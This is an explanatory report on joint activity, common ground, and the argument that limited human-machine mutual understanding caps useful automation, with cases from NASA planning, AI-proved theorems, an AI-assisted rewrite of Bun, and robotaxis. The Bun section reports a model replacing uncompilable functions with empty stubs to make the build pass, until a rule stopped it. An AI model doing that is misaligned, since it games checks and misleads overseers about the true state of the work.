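# How limits on mutual understanding between people and machines limit automation in joint work

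## Joint activity and what it asks of its participants

Joint activity is work that two or more parties intend to do together, with each one's actions depending on the other's. Playing a duet and passing a baton in a relay race are both examples. Since the early 2000s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have applied the idea to work in which one party is a machine, such as an autopilot, a robot, or a software agent (a program that pursues a task with some independence). They hold that the person and the machine must be able to predict, interpret and redirect each other. Researchers disagree about how far this requirement limits useful automation, and much of the debate uses terms that psychologists and computer scientists first developed for other purposes.

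Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods brought most of those terms together in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). They drew on the psychology of conversation, studies of pilots and cockpit automation, and attempts to program software agents that work in teams.

### A convoy of two cars

Their best illustration involves no machine except the cars. They simplified it from a story that Cohen and Levesque told in *Teamwork* (1991).

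Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he can follow her. This will fail if Alice drives as she might alone, hurrying through traffic and running red lights. She needs to know that he is behind her, and he needs to know that she has agreed to lead. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following, but Bob never learns that she was told. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back in search of him. When he briefly takes a wrong turn, she may decide that he has recognised the neighbourhood and drive on. If they had agreed on the plan face to face, Alice would have slowed down and passed up a shorter but more complicated route, and each would have been obliged to signal the other before heading off alone.

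A careless go-between is only part of the problem. In an earlier treatment of the convoy, *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) argued that individual intentions are not enough to hold it together, even if both drivers fully intend to do their part and each knows this of the other. If the leader realises that he has no idea where the follower lives, nothing in the two intentions stops him from speeding away. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may assume the follower now knows his way home, and a follower who foresees this mistake may not dare to pull over. The convoy can fail without anyone behaving badly, because it is enough for each driver to think the other might privately have reached some conclusion about the trip.

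### What makes an activity joint

Klein and colleagues built on a general account by Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist of language. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) defined a joint action as one that an ensemble of people carries out by acting in coordination with each other. If Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers performed the steps of a waltz in separate rooms, their steps would not make a waltz. A pianist can play one part of a Mozart duet alone or with a partner, and someone who hears only that part might notice no difference. In the duet, however, the pianist fits every entrance and change of tempo to the partner's playing. Clark called what each player does in the duet a participatory action, and what the soloist does an autonomous one.

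Clark wanted to show that speaking and listening are participatory actions too, and that conversation is something two people do together. People usually talk to carry out some other joint activity. Clark noted in *Joint activities* (1996), a chapter of the same book, that someone who phones a sister for an address will later report getting the address, not the acts of speaking.

Klein and colleagues extended the analysis of conversation to coordinated work of every kind. They compared conversation with relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high-school football teams, partly to find out where the comparison fails. People in conversation take turns and build something together, but a model drawn from conversation leaves out following a plan, taking direction from a leader, and the tight timing of a baton pass. Older definitions of coordination had the opposite fault, in their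 view. Klein had earlier defined it as acting in concert towards a common goal by means of a script that everyone understands, but strangers on a motorway have no script beyond the rules of the road and no common goal beyond safety.

Two criteria remained after the comparison. The parties must intend to work together, and their work must be interdependent. They can have almost any motive for working together, including an order from a boss. Their work is interdependent when one party's actions depend on, or could be helped by, the other's. For a joint activity, Klein and colleagues require this dependence to be significant and mutual.

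Two researchers who agree to write half of a paper each and combine the halves at the end are working in parallel. They share a goal, but neither needs to know what the other is writing in order to carry on. Army units that set out on related missions under one timetable and then have no further contact are also working in parallel. The researchers' work becomes joint if they instead draft an outline together and the second reworks her argument whenever the first changes a definition. The task is still to write a paper together, but they have divided it differently, so each needs to know more about the other during the work.

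### The Basic Compact

Alice and Bob had no Basic Compact when the friend arranged things for them. Klein and colleagues use this term for the usually tacit agreement to work together, maintain shared understanding, and tell each other before dropping out. The compact also commits the parties to some alignment of goals, which typically means that someone gives up a short-term aim for a longer-term one, as Alice gives up the quick route. The longer-term goal need not be shared. For example, two people in a furious argument have a Basic Compact as long as they want the argument to continue.

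The parties to such an agreement keep renewing it by acknowledging signals, showing how they have understood them, and indicating what they are about to do. The agreement also varies in strength. International peacekeeping missions, whose members come from different places and cultures, may have trouble maintaining it, and some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complicated interactions.

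The duty to speak up before leaving has a precise form in the work of Levesque and colleagues, who wrote it in a logic of belief, goals and time. Let *p* be the goal, say that the convoy has got Bob to a point from which he knows his way. Two agents are jointly committed to *p* when three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, where mutual belief means roughly that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.
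- They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* has come true, that it never will, or that their reason for wanting it has lapsed, they go on mutually believing that each of them has at least a "weak goal" concerning *p*.

An agent has a weak goal to achieve *p* if it does not yet believe that *p* is true and wants it to be, or if it believes that *p* has come true, or never will, and wants both parties to know this. An agent who privately discovers that the job is finished or hopeless is therefore released from the job but becomes committed to telling the other. When Bob recognises his own street, he may stop following Alice, but he has to let her know rather than simply turn off. Levesque and colleagues suggest that contracts usually specify concrete deliverables for the same reason, since the contractor has to do the work and be able to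 show that it is done.

Their result depends on the strong assumption that the agents can always reach mutual belief in the end. Drivers who lose each other at a junction may have no way to do so. The logic allows an escape clause for such cases, such as an expiry date after which both parties regard the commitment as void, but they have to agree on it beforehand.

Programmers found independently that leaving out this duty can do a lot of damage. In the mid-1990s Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was building teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training. Each pilot was a separate program, and the programmers had written coordination plans for the situations they expected. Tambe reported in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* that these plans kept failing in unexpected situations. In one run, a company commander broke off an engagement and flew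 home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the helicopters behind it waited indefinitely for its report. Adding a special rule after each failure helped only briefly, because new failures appeared as the missions grew. Tambe then gave the programs STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint commitments of the kind just described, with about 300 rules that did not depend on the particular mission. He used it for two kinds of helicopter mission and for simulated soccer. The programs could now work out for themselves when they had a duty to message their teammates, and they also took into account the drawbacks of sending the message.

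It is less clear how minimal a Basic Compact can be. Cohen and Levesque deny that ordinary traffic involves any teamwork, although signs and rules coordinate the drivers. Klein and colleagues hold that drivers have a Basic Compact to follow the rules, and they interpret emergency blinkers as a driver's signal that some of those rules are temporarily suspended. This view is hard to reconcile with their own first criterion, since drivers who will never meet hardly intend to work together on anything. But it shows how much strangers rely on each other's predictability, even when nobody would call them a team.

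### Prediction and common ground

Mutual predictability, which the chapter by Klein and colleagues calls "interpredictability", is each party's ability to foresee the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Each party also needs a fair estimate of how long the other will take, how hard the task is and whether the other has the skill for it. Because the parties plan around each other, each has a duty to be predictable as well as an interest in predicting. Shared routines help partly by making inaction informative. If a colleague who would always react to a certain warning does nothing, the warning has probably not appeared.

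People often predict what others will do by assuming that others see what they see and would act as they would. This is reasonable in many settings, but imagining the situation from the other party's position works better. Doing so draws on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and use to interpret each other.

Klein and colleagues show what common ground makes possible with an exchange between two anaesthesiologists during brain surgery. The patient's heart rate had dropped, and the resident's correction had overshot. The senior anaesthesiologist came back into the room, glanced at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning that the heart was beating too fast. The resident answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", or too slow. An outsider would understand almost nothing of this exchange, but in a few words the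 senior doctor had described the patient's state and invited an explanation, and the resident had given one.

The paper follows Clark in dividing common ground into three parts, which the convoy illustrates. The first is initial common ground, which is what the parties bring with them. Both drivers know the rules of the road, and both know that Bob does not know the way. The second is the public events so far, such as the agreement at the party and the turns already taken. The third is the current state of the activity, here the positions of the two cars and the indicator flashing on Alice's. People can get a good deal of information from a physical scene like this without speaking, but they can also wrongly assume that they are reading it the same way.

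People must continually build, check and repair their common ground, a process called grounding. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) illustrate it in *Grounding in Communication* with a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" and answers no only after he says yes. On their analysis, the man had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he finished the sentence, because something enters common ground only after one party presents it and the other accepts it. Silence is weak evidence of acceptance, so people look for positive evidence, such as a nod, a murmured "uh huh", or a next remark that makes sense only if the listener understood.

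People aim for what Clark and Brennan call "a criterion sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding, and that criterion varies with the purpose. A nod is enough in gossip, whereas callers to directory enquiries in Britain repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. The parties can also know different things, as a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist do, and Klein and colleagues think that reconciling such differences may improve the work even though it takes extra repair. The parties mostly need shared knowledge of each other's roles, abilities, goals, fatigue and time pressure. Common ground can also fail without anyone noticing, when one party wrongly assumes that the other has received and understood something.

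### Seeing and redirecting

Two further terms come from research on automation. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) is about people and machines that share control of a dangerous, changing process. Christoffersen and Woods argued that many of these combinations work only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate and cooperate badly, although investigators had traditionally blamed human error when a combination failed. They asked designers to build in two properties from the beginning.

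Observability is the degree to which the others can see a party's state, knowledge and intentions. For a machine, Christoffersen and Woods say, this means the operator should be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Flight management systems, the most automated equipment on an airliner's flight deck, could fall short of this. Klein and colleagues cite the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who wrote in 1989 that the systems often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Observability also helps maintain common ground, since each party can update its picture of the other only from what it can see. Much of this is seeing how far a partner's work has got, which is much easier when the partner can judge and report its own progress.

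Directability is one party's ability to change what another is doing as conditions change. If Bob flashes his headlights and Alice slows down, she is directable. Operators of a machine must be able to redirect it smoothly once they see a reason to step in. Observability and directability are each of limited use without the other. A relay runner who sees a teammate tiring, and starts more slowly to take the baton early, is adjusting to what he observes. If he could also call out and change the teammate's path, he would be directing as well.

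### What coordination costs

All this takes time and effort that the parties could have spent on the task. This is called coordination cost, and Klein and colleagues list four kinds, drawn from earlier studies. Synchronisation cost is the time one party loses waiting for another to finish, as when Alice waits beyond a traffic light until Bob gets through. Communication cost is the effort of managing a handover or an exchange of information. Redirection cost arises when somebody has changed the plan but not everyone has heard yet. If Alice decides to take the ring road, Bob wastes every mile he drives along the old route before he finds out. Diagnosis cost is the extra effort of finding out what went wrong when several parties were involved.

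The effort of coordinating limits how many participants can usefully share a task. Four runners typically share a 400-metre relay. Twenty-four would each be fresher, but they would have to pass the baton twenty-three times, and the time lost in handovers would cancel the gain.

The parties can shift the work of coordinating more easily than they can eliminate it. Effort spent early on common ground makes later messages shorter, as it did for the anaesthesiologists, while a team that saves effort by signalling less runs a greater risk of breakdown. The effort also depends on the medium. Saying "okay" on the telephone takes almost no effort and can be timed exactly, but Clark and Brennan observed that an "okay" typed into a shared screen is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. They argued that people in conversation try to minimize the total work of both parties, which is why a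 speaker will blurt out half a description and let the listener finish it. According to Cohen and Levesque, people accept the overhead of joint work, even when they could do the work alone, because they can expect to share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

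## The claim that shared understanding limits useful automation

A machine can undermine the agreement behind joint work if it takes over more of the task but is hard for its human partner to follow. Several of the researchers who applied the idea of joint activity to machines came to think this happens often. Their position, the limit claim, is that the gains from more sophisticated automation in joint activity stop or reverse unless mutual understanding also grows.

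No single publication contains the whole argument. At its strongest it runs as follows:

1. Joint work requires each party to predict the other well enough to plan around it.
2. People manage this because they share common ground and keep it in repair.
3. Machines are worse than people both at maintaining common ground and at predicting and being predictable.
4. As a machine becomes more autonomous, the person spends less effort directing it but finds it harder to know what it is doing and what it will do next.
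5. Beyond some level of autonomy, losing track of the machine costs more than the saved effort is worth, and the team as a whole performs worse.

Klein and colleagues supplied most of the first three steps in 2004. The last two come mainly from Matthew Johnson, who studies robots at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and his co-authors, including Bradshaw and Feltovich from Klein's group.

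### Why machines make weaker partners

Predictability is so central to joint activity that *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination in Human and Machine* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) includes it in the definition. Klein and colleagues call common ground perhaps the most important basis for predictability.

Even all-human teams can coordinate only so well, and some simplify their plans because of it. Klein and colleagues mention this in passing and offer no data, but the same reasoning underlies the claim about automation. Even if every member of a team is highly skilled, the plan cannot be more complicated than their coordination allows. Organisations with high staff turnover face a similar problem. Their members have little experience of each other, so they rely on explicit procedures to make everyone predictable.

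The difficulty is greater with machines because the two sides are unequal. Klein and colleagues describe a "basic coordinative asymmetry" between people and automata, meaning that a machine cannot be a full member of a team as another person can. They give the example of the online route planners of the time, which could find a traveller the fastest route, the shortest one, or one that avoided highways, but not the least confusing one. That would have required information about which parts of the area she already knew and which landmarks she was likely to recognise. The asymmetry also affects people's understanding of the machine, because they usually cannot predict what it will do by asking what they would do in its position.

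When a person and a machine have limited understanding of each other, the person has to compensate. Klein and colleagues compare automated assistance to a five-year-old's help with the dishes, which may not reduce the adult's effort at all because the adult spends the time saved on washing monitoring the child.

Later in 2004, members of the group turned this analysis into ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Four concern mutual understanding. A machine should model what its partners intend and how they are getting on, behave predictably and predict others' behavior, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret its partners' signals. Another four concern agreement and control. The machine should be able to enter into a Basic Compact, take direction, negotiate over goals, and plan so that others can contribute. The last two require all the partners to direct each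 other's attention without overloading it, and to limit the effort that coordination takes.

These are design goals, and a machine could fall short of all ten and still be worth having. The list doesn't imply that making a machine more autonomous would make the team worse. But Klein and colleagues also noticed that a machine's intelligence and autonomy work against people's confidence that they can predict it, partly because a machine that adapts more is harder to anticipate.

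### Workload and opacity

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) argued against the conventional wisdom that more autonomy makes a system better, and quoted a US Department of Defense plan to pursue greater autonomy in its unmanned systems. They warned that in complex joint activity, more autonomy "can eventually lead to degraded performance" if designers neglect what the team needs to manage its interdependence.

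In their account, letting a robot make more of its own decisions has two opposing effects. It reduces the burden of managing the robot. Someone who has to steer a robot through every movement can do little else, and each decision the robot takes over frees some of that person's time. But it can also increase opacity, which is a team member's inability to stay aware enough of another's state and actions to work well with it. The person no longer sees the decisions that the robot has taken over, so opacity rises unless designers provide some other way to follow them.

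Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) describes the same progression in military robots. The operator of a fully remote-controlled robot is its caretaker. Operators of a highly autonomous robot ask what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, much as airline pilots did about their flight management systems.

Opacity is different from malfunction, and the difference matters for the argument. An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Coactive Design*, separates two senses of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can take care of itself in a given task, and self-directed if it is free to act without outside control. If people let a machine direct itself beyond its competence, they are trusting it too much, and better engineering may solve the problem. Opacity, however, can remain even when the machine is reliable and has only as much freedom as it can handle.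 Suppose a warehouse robot correctly works out which shelf to empty next. A worker who does not know what it has chosen may still walk to the same shelf and waste the trip.

Johnson and colleagues predicted from these two effects that team performance would rise with autonomy, peak and then fall. They tested this in Blocks World for Teams, a simulated block-collecting task, using a software partner that never made mistakes. They called the peak an inflection point, although mathematically it is a maximum.

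The directions of the two effects alone do not establish that performance peaks. There is some reason to expect a peak, because once the person no longer spends any effort on directing the machine, further autonomy cannot reduce that effort. The harm from opacity has no such obvious limit, but it need not keep growing either. If the machine takes over so much of the work that the person has little left to coordinate, losing track of the machine may do almost no harm. Whether performance falls therefore depends on how much interdependence remains, so the last step of the argument is empirical.

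*The autonomy paradox* also cites a rule that the robotics researcher Robin Murphy drew from studies of search-and-rescue operations. According to the rule, robots in the field always fall short of the autonomy their designers aimed for, which creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with people. This suggests why opacity often goes unaddressed, since a designer who expects the robot to manage alone has little reason to build the displays and controls people will need when it cannot.

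### How misreadings accumulate

A simple calculation, which is this report's own and not drawn from these works, shows why a machine's choices are harder to predict over longer stretches of autonomous work. Suppose a person anticipates each choice correctly with probability *p*, and that the choices are independent. The probability of anticipating *n* choices in a row is then *p*ⁿ.

Even with *p* = 0.95, the probability of getting through 13 unchecked choices without a misreading is only about 51%, and at 14 choices it falls below 50%. With *p* = 0.99, the probability stays above 50% for up to 68 choices. The chain can be about five times as long because the rate of misreading falls from 5% to 1%.

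The person can get this improvement without becoming a better forecaster. If the two parties catch and repair 80% of misreadings before they do any harm, only a fifth of the original 5% remains, and 0.95 becomes 0.99. Catching 90% gives 0.995 and a chain of 138 choices. So if a machine can make ten times as many choices before it needs help, its partner can follow it at the same odds only if the two also eliminate about 90% of the misreadings. This is one way to quantify the idea that machine ability and mutual understanding have to grow together.

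The assumption that misreadings are independent is unrealistic. Someone who has misunderstood the machine's goal will probably misread many choices in a row, while someone who has understood it may misread almost none. For the same average accuracy, this clustering makes faultless chains more common and failures more severe. In an extreme case, if one person in twenty misunderstands everything and the other nineteen understand everything, 95% of people can follow a chain of any length. A worker also usually has to foresee only the choices that affect her own plans, and the count starts again each time she checks on the machine. The figures therefore show how sensitive the appropriate length of unattended operation is to misreadings that nobody catches, but they can't be used to set that length for a real machine.

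### Teaming intelligence and the autonomy paradox

Johnson and Vera (2019) make the most general version of the claim that shared understanding limits useful automation. In *No AI Is an Island*, they argue that growth in what machines can do "must go hand in hand" with growth in how well people and machines can interact. In their view, machines usually become harder to use as they become more intelligent. Alonso Vera heads the division at NASA's Ames Research Center that studies how people and systems work together.

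Johnson and Vera argued that machines lack teaming intelligence, which they define as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. A machine needs to know where its work depends on someone else's. It also needs ways to act on that knowledge, such as asking for help, and the judgement to tell when a request is worth the interruption. Johnson and Vera wanted these needs to influence which abilities engineers build in the first place, because they did not think engineers could add teaming intelligence as a separate module at the end.

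They give pilot training as one example, writing that more advanced airliners typically require longer training for a type rating (the qualification to fly a particular model) than their predecessors did. The example is weak support because they give no figures or source, and training might lengthen for reasons that have little to do with automation.

A second example is the US military's "autonomy paradox", in which systems meant to reduce the need for operators end up requiring more people to support them. Armed Forces Journal illustrated it with unmanned aircraft, which fly without a crew but need several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground to get useful data from their cameras. Poor mutual understanding may not explain all of this. An aircraft that collects more video will need more people to watch the footage, however easy the aircraft is to understand.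 The paradox shows that automation can move work elsewhere and add to the total, which is compatible with the claim that shared understanding limits useful automation but does not establish it.

Johnson and Vera give more detail about the US Navy's littoral combat ship. Its designers equipped it with so much automation that it could largely sail itself, leaving a small crew free for the mission. The ship sailed with about 55 people, close to the target of 45 and about a third of a frigate's crew. But those crews trained for 18 months, compared with the usual six. Their average age was 30, against 21 on other navy ships, and only sailors in the upper grades could do the work. With a third of the people and three times the training for each, the total amount of training was roughly the same as for a frigate, but the ship could achieve about a third of a frigate's operational goals.

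Johnson and Vera say that the automation performed as promised and blame requirements that left out the crew. They suspect that the designers put relatively little effort into teamwork between crew and machinery, but acknowledge that they have no data on this. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation. If a ship with a third of the crew can do a third of the work, the navy may just have cut the crew too far. Under either explanation, automating the ship further did not make each sailor more productive.

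### A limit that moves with design

None of these authors opposes autonomy. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues say that a machine with too little autonomy is a burden on its team. They describe a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence, in which a machine must be able to do some things alone before it can be much use as a partner. They object to treating independence as the final goal.

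A planning program for NASA's Mars rovers shows how a redesign can shift the limit. In 2002, according to Johnson and Vera, NASA Ames gave the mission's engineers an AI planner. The engineers would enter the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, press a button labelled "Plan All", and receive a schedule that fitted in as much science as the rover's resources allowed. The schedules looked scrambled to people, so the engineers nicknamed the planner "the blender". They found its plans extremely difficult to check or change, and they could not always express a constraint exactly as the scientists meant it. The mission nearly dropped the planner before the rovers had landed.

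The engineers first asked for a way to pin activities in place. A team of interaction designers made that change, but after watching the planning process they concluded that the underlying problem was that the program moved things for no reason the engineers could see. Together with the AI team, the designers developed an algorithm that still optimised the whole plan but changed the engineers' own placements as little as possible. The engineers could then produce plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA went on to use the planner for later Mars missions and for crew schedules on the International Space Station. Vera led work on the rovers' mission software, so this is an insider's account, and it includes no measurements. It does show that a machine can be made easier to work with without taking decisions away from it.

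The two kinds of progress can even come from the same change. Johnson and Vera point out that early Roomba vacuum cleaners moved at random, while the later 980 model built a map. The map shortened the robot's cleaning route and let an app show the owner which areas were clean. The added capability made this machine easier to observe, so opacity does not have to rise with autonomy. Johnson and colleagues predicted that opacity would rise where designers had provided no support for managing interdependence.

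Such support is often hard to add later. In joint work, as *Coactive Design* puts it, "one can only give if the others can take". A person may know a better way round an obstacle, but a robot cannot use that knowledge if its navigation software cannot accept advice. Klein and colleagues had described another approach, in which people set explicit policies that limit what a software agent may do, and a separate system enforces them. The agent is free to act within those limits, so people may not be able to foresee exactly what it will do, but they can be confident that it will not go beyond them. They can also tighten the limits while the agent is running.

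The claim is also restricted to interdependent work. Johnson and colleagues concede that small, simple tasks often benefit from automation, but they see no guarantee that more complex joint activity will benefit too. The claim does not cover work that people and machines can do in parallel. How much this restriction excludes depends on how broadly one understands interdependence. Johnson and Vera distinguish required interdependence, as when one party needs another's output, from opportunistic interdependence, as when one party could usefully warn another of something unexpected. Nearly all work includes some opportunistic interdependence, and they find it even in vacuuming. But a team that misses an opportunity to help may still do the job adequately, so the limit should be much less severe in such cases than when one party cannot proceed without the other.

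A movable limit is harder to test than a fixed one, because its defenders could explain away any result by crediting successes to good design and blaming failures on neglected interdependence. An experimenter can test the claim by giving the machine more autonomy while keeping the means of interaction the same. If the claim is right, team performance should eventually level off or fall where the work stays interdependent. Improving mutual understanding without changing the machine's autonomy should also raise performance, especially when the parties depend more on each other.

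Some of the claims behind the argument were assessments of the technology of the time. In 2004 Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people have, and that few agents could read an operator's signals with any real understanding. At most, they imagined that a future agent might take part in a team as a young child does, interpreting language literally and missing nuance. Feltovich and colleagues wrote that machines could not "as yet" sense and communicate enough of their own state for others to judge their progress. As late as 2019, Johnson and Vera considered dogs far better teammates than the most sophisticated technology in use. Language models can now hold a conversation, ask what someone meant and explain a plan, so each of these judgements needs new evidence before anyone relies on it.

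Two other claims are meant to apply to machines of any period. Charles Billings, an aviation researcher, and Woods expected the asymmetry between people and machines to always make human-machine teams difficult to design, though better machines could prove them wrong. Klein and colleagues hold that common ground, even between people, is never perfect and keeps eroding, because the parties see different information and interpret changes differently. A machine as good as a person at maintaining common ground would still face this problem, and its partners would still have to spend time repairing it.

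## The view that enough autonomy removes the limit

Advocates of greater autonomy can answer the limit claim by proposing to remove the need for common ground. If common ground keeps eroding between any two partners, the surest remedy may be to give the machine the whole task and leave the person out. Similarly, if Bob had owned a good map, he would not have needed to follow Alice, and neither driver would have had to slow down, signal or guess what the other knew.

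Autonomy can remove the limit if nobody else's actions depend on the machine's choices while it works, and if someone can check the result without reconstructing how the machine got there. Opacity then does almost no harm. A person may misread some of the machine's choices, but none of her plans depend on them, and if the result is wrong, the machine can try again. Keeping a person involved may even make the result worse, as some comparisons of human-AI teams with machines working alone have found.

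On this view, NASA's first Mars planner ran into trouble because it was only partly autonomous and still needed the engineers to check its plans. Team performance might fall as a machine becomes more autonomous and then rise again once the machine needs no partner. Johnson and colleagues could accept this, since they restrict their claim to interdependent work. The two sides disagree about how much work has to stay interdependent.

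### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to meeting both conditions. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had settled a central question about quantum computers. The proof shows that a quantum computer cannot decide whether a random string has some property by reading exponentially fewer bits of it than an ordinary computer would need.

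The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* whose variables each equal 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The variance *v* of such a polynomial measures how much its value varies across inputs, and a variable's influence measures how much the value changes on average when that variable flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that at least one variable must have an influence no smaller than some fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many variables there are. A quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, so if the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential input bit, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the probability hardly varies.

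The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had already worked through it. He did not know how much PSI's system and the model had each contributed, but his confidence did not depend on knowing. An earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to contain an error. Lean finds such errors mechanically, without a reader having to follow the proof.

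Other researchers have begun to trust proofs on the same basis. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and hoped to return to the stronger one. OpenAI later produced a proof of the stronger theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because he had heard there was a Lean version.

Searching for a proof affects nobody else, and a failed approach wastes only computing time. Mathematicians still have to check that the machine is proving the statement they intended, since Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reported that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so there is much less to check.

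People also have to work out what a theorem means for their field, which they can't learn from a certificate. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August read the full proof and wrote a shorter exposition for other experts. A computer scientist, meanwhile, told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. According to Aaronson, the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. He was also tired, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest so many solved problems. The same month brought a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda, supply initial strategies and make sense of the results. Limited mutual understanding did not stop the machines from proving these theorems,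 but it may slow people's use of them.

### A software rewrite in eleven days

Software is harder to certify because most programs have no complete statement of what they should do. Bun, a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, had a partial substitute in its large test suite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described how he used the tests to move the whole program to another programming language.

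Jarred Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage much of a program's memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner had a pre-release Anthropic model translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the job took 11 days. At list prices it would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this account comes from an employee of the company whose model did the work.

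Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could run the same ones on the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between Bun's actual and expected behavior. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He also checked by hand that the tests were really running.

These tests checked only behaviour, and only in situations that someone had thought to test. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case the model put a necessary action inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the action was removed too. In another, the model set a size limit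 to a placeholder value and left a comment, in effect a message to a partner, that a later phase would supply the real one. Nobody acted on the comment, and the placeholder stayed in the merged code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

Sumner also had to steer the model often. Before it translated anything, he spent about three hours discussing with it how to convert Zig patterns to Rust. The model wrote a guide based on the discussion, which Sumner reviewed and tested on three files. When he started on all 1,448 files, copies of the model ran commands that changed their shared files, and within about two minutes they were interfering with each other's work. He had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, when the goal was to get the whole program to compile, the model replaced functions that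 would not compile with empty stubs. Sumner added a rule for the copies that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and having the model revise its own instructions.

So Sumner needed to notice when the model had misunderstood the purpose of a stage and be able to redirect it, but he did not need to predict each line. These mistakes did little harm because nobody was using the half-finished program yet. He had also planned for the work to be easy to follow afterwards. The translation stayed so close to the original that he thought anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust. This let the engineers keep most of their common ground about the old program.

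The speed of the work also removed some of the need for coordination. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old program, which someone must then add to the new one. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. Colleagues can change much less in 11 days, so a faster machine can reduce interdependence even if it is no easier to understand. But most software projects do not start with a million trustworthy comparisons, and Bun had them only because people had spent years deciding how it should behave.

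### Cars without a driver

Any human check on a car's driving has to happen during the journey. The case for removing the driver rests on the danger of sharing control, and it draws partly on human factors research. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, whom designers typically leave responsible for abnormal conditions. A driver in a mostly automated car has the same job, because the car handles the easy stretches and hands over at a difficult moment to someone who has not been driving. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris drew a similar warning from aviation, where investigators had attributed some accidents to problems of workload and awareness.

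In 2012 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees promised to keep watching the road, but Google later reported that one of them had turned round to look for a laptop in the back seat at 65 miles per hour. The company concluded that people trust such a car too quickly to be a reliable backup, and decided to build one that would not need a human backup. Ford announced in 2016 that it would also build such a car, without a steering wheel or pedals. It never delivered one, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company that was developing the technology.

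Google accepted much of the claim that there is a limit. It argued for more autonomy because a driver who cannot keep track of a capable car is a poor partner for it. Use of this approach has since expanded. Waymo's service covered 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month the company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a state record, although its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it added almost 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

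Self-driving cars make so many similar journeys that people can judge them by their record without following any particular decision. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are generally cautious about how fast AI will change society, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

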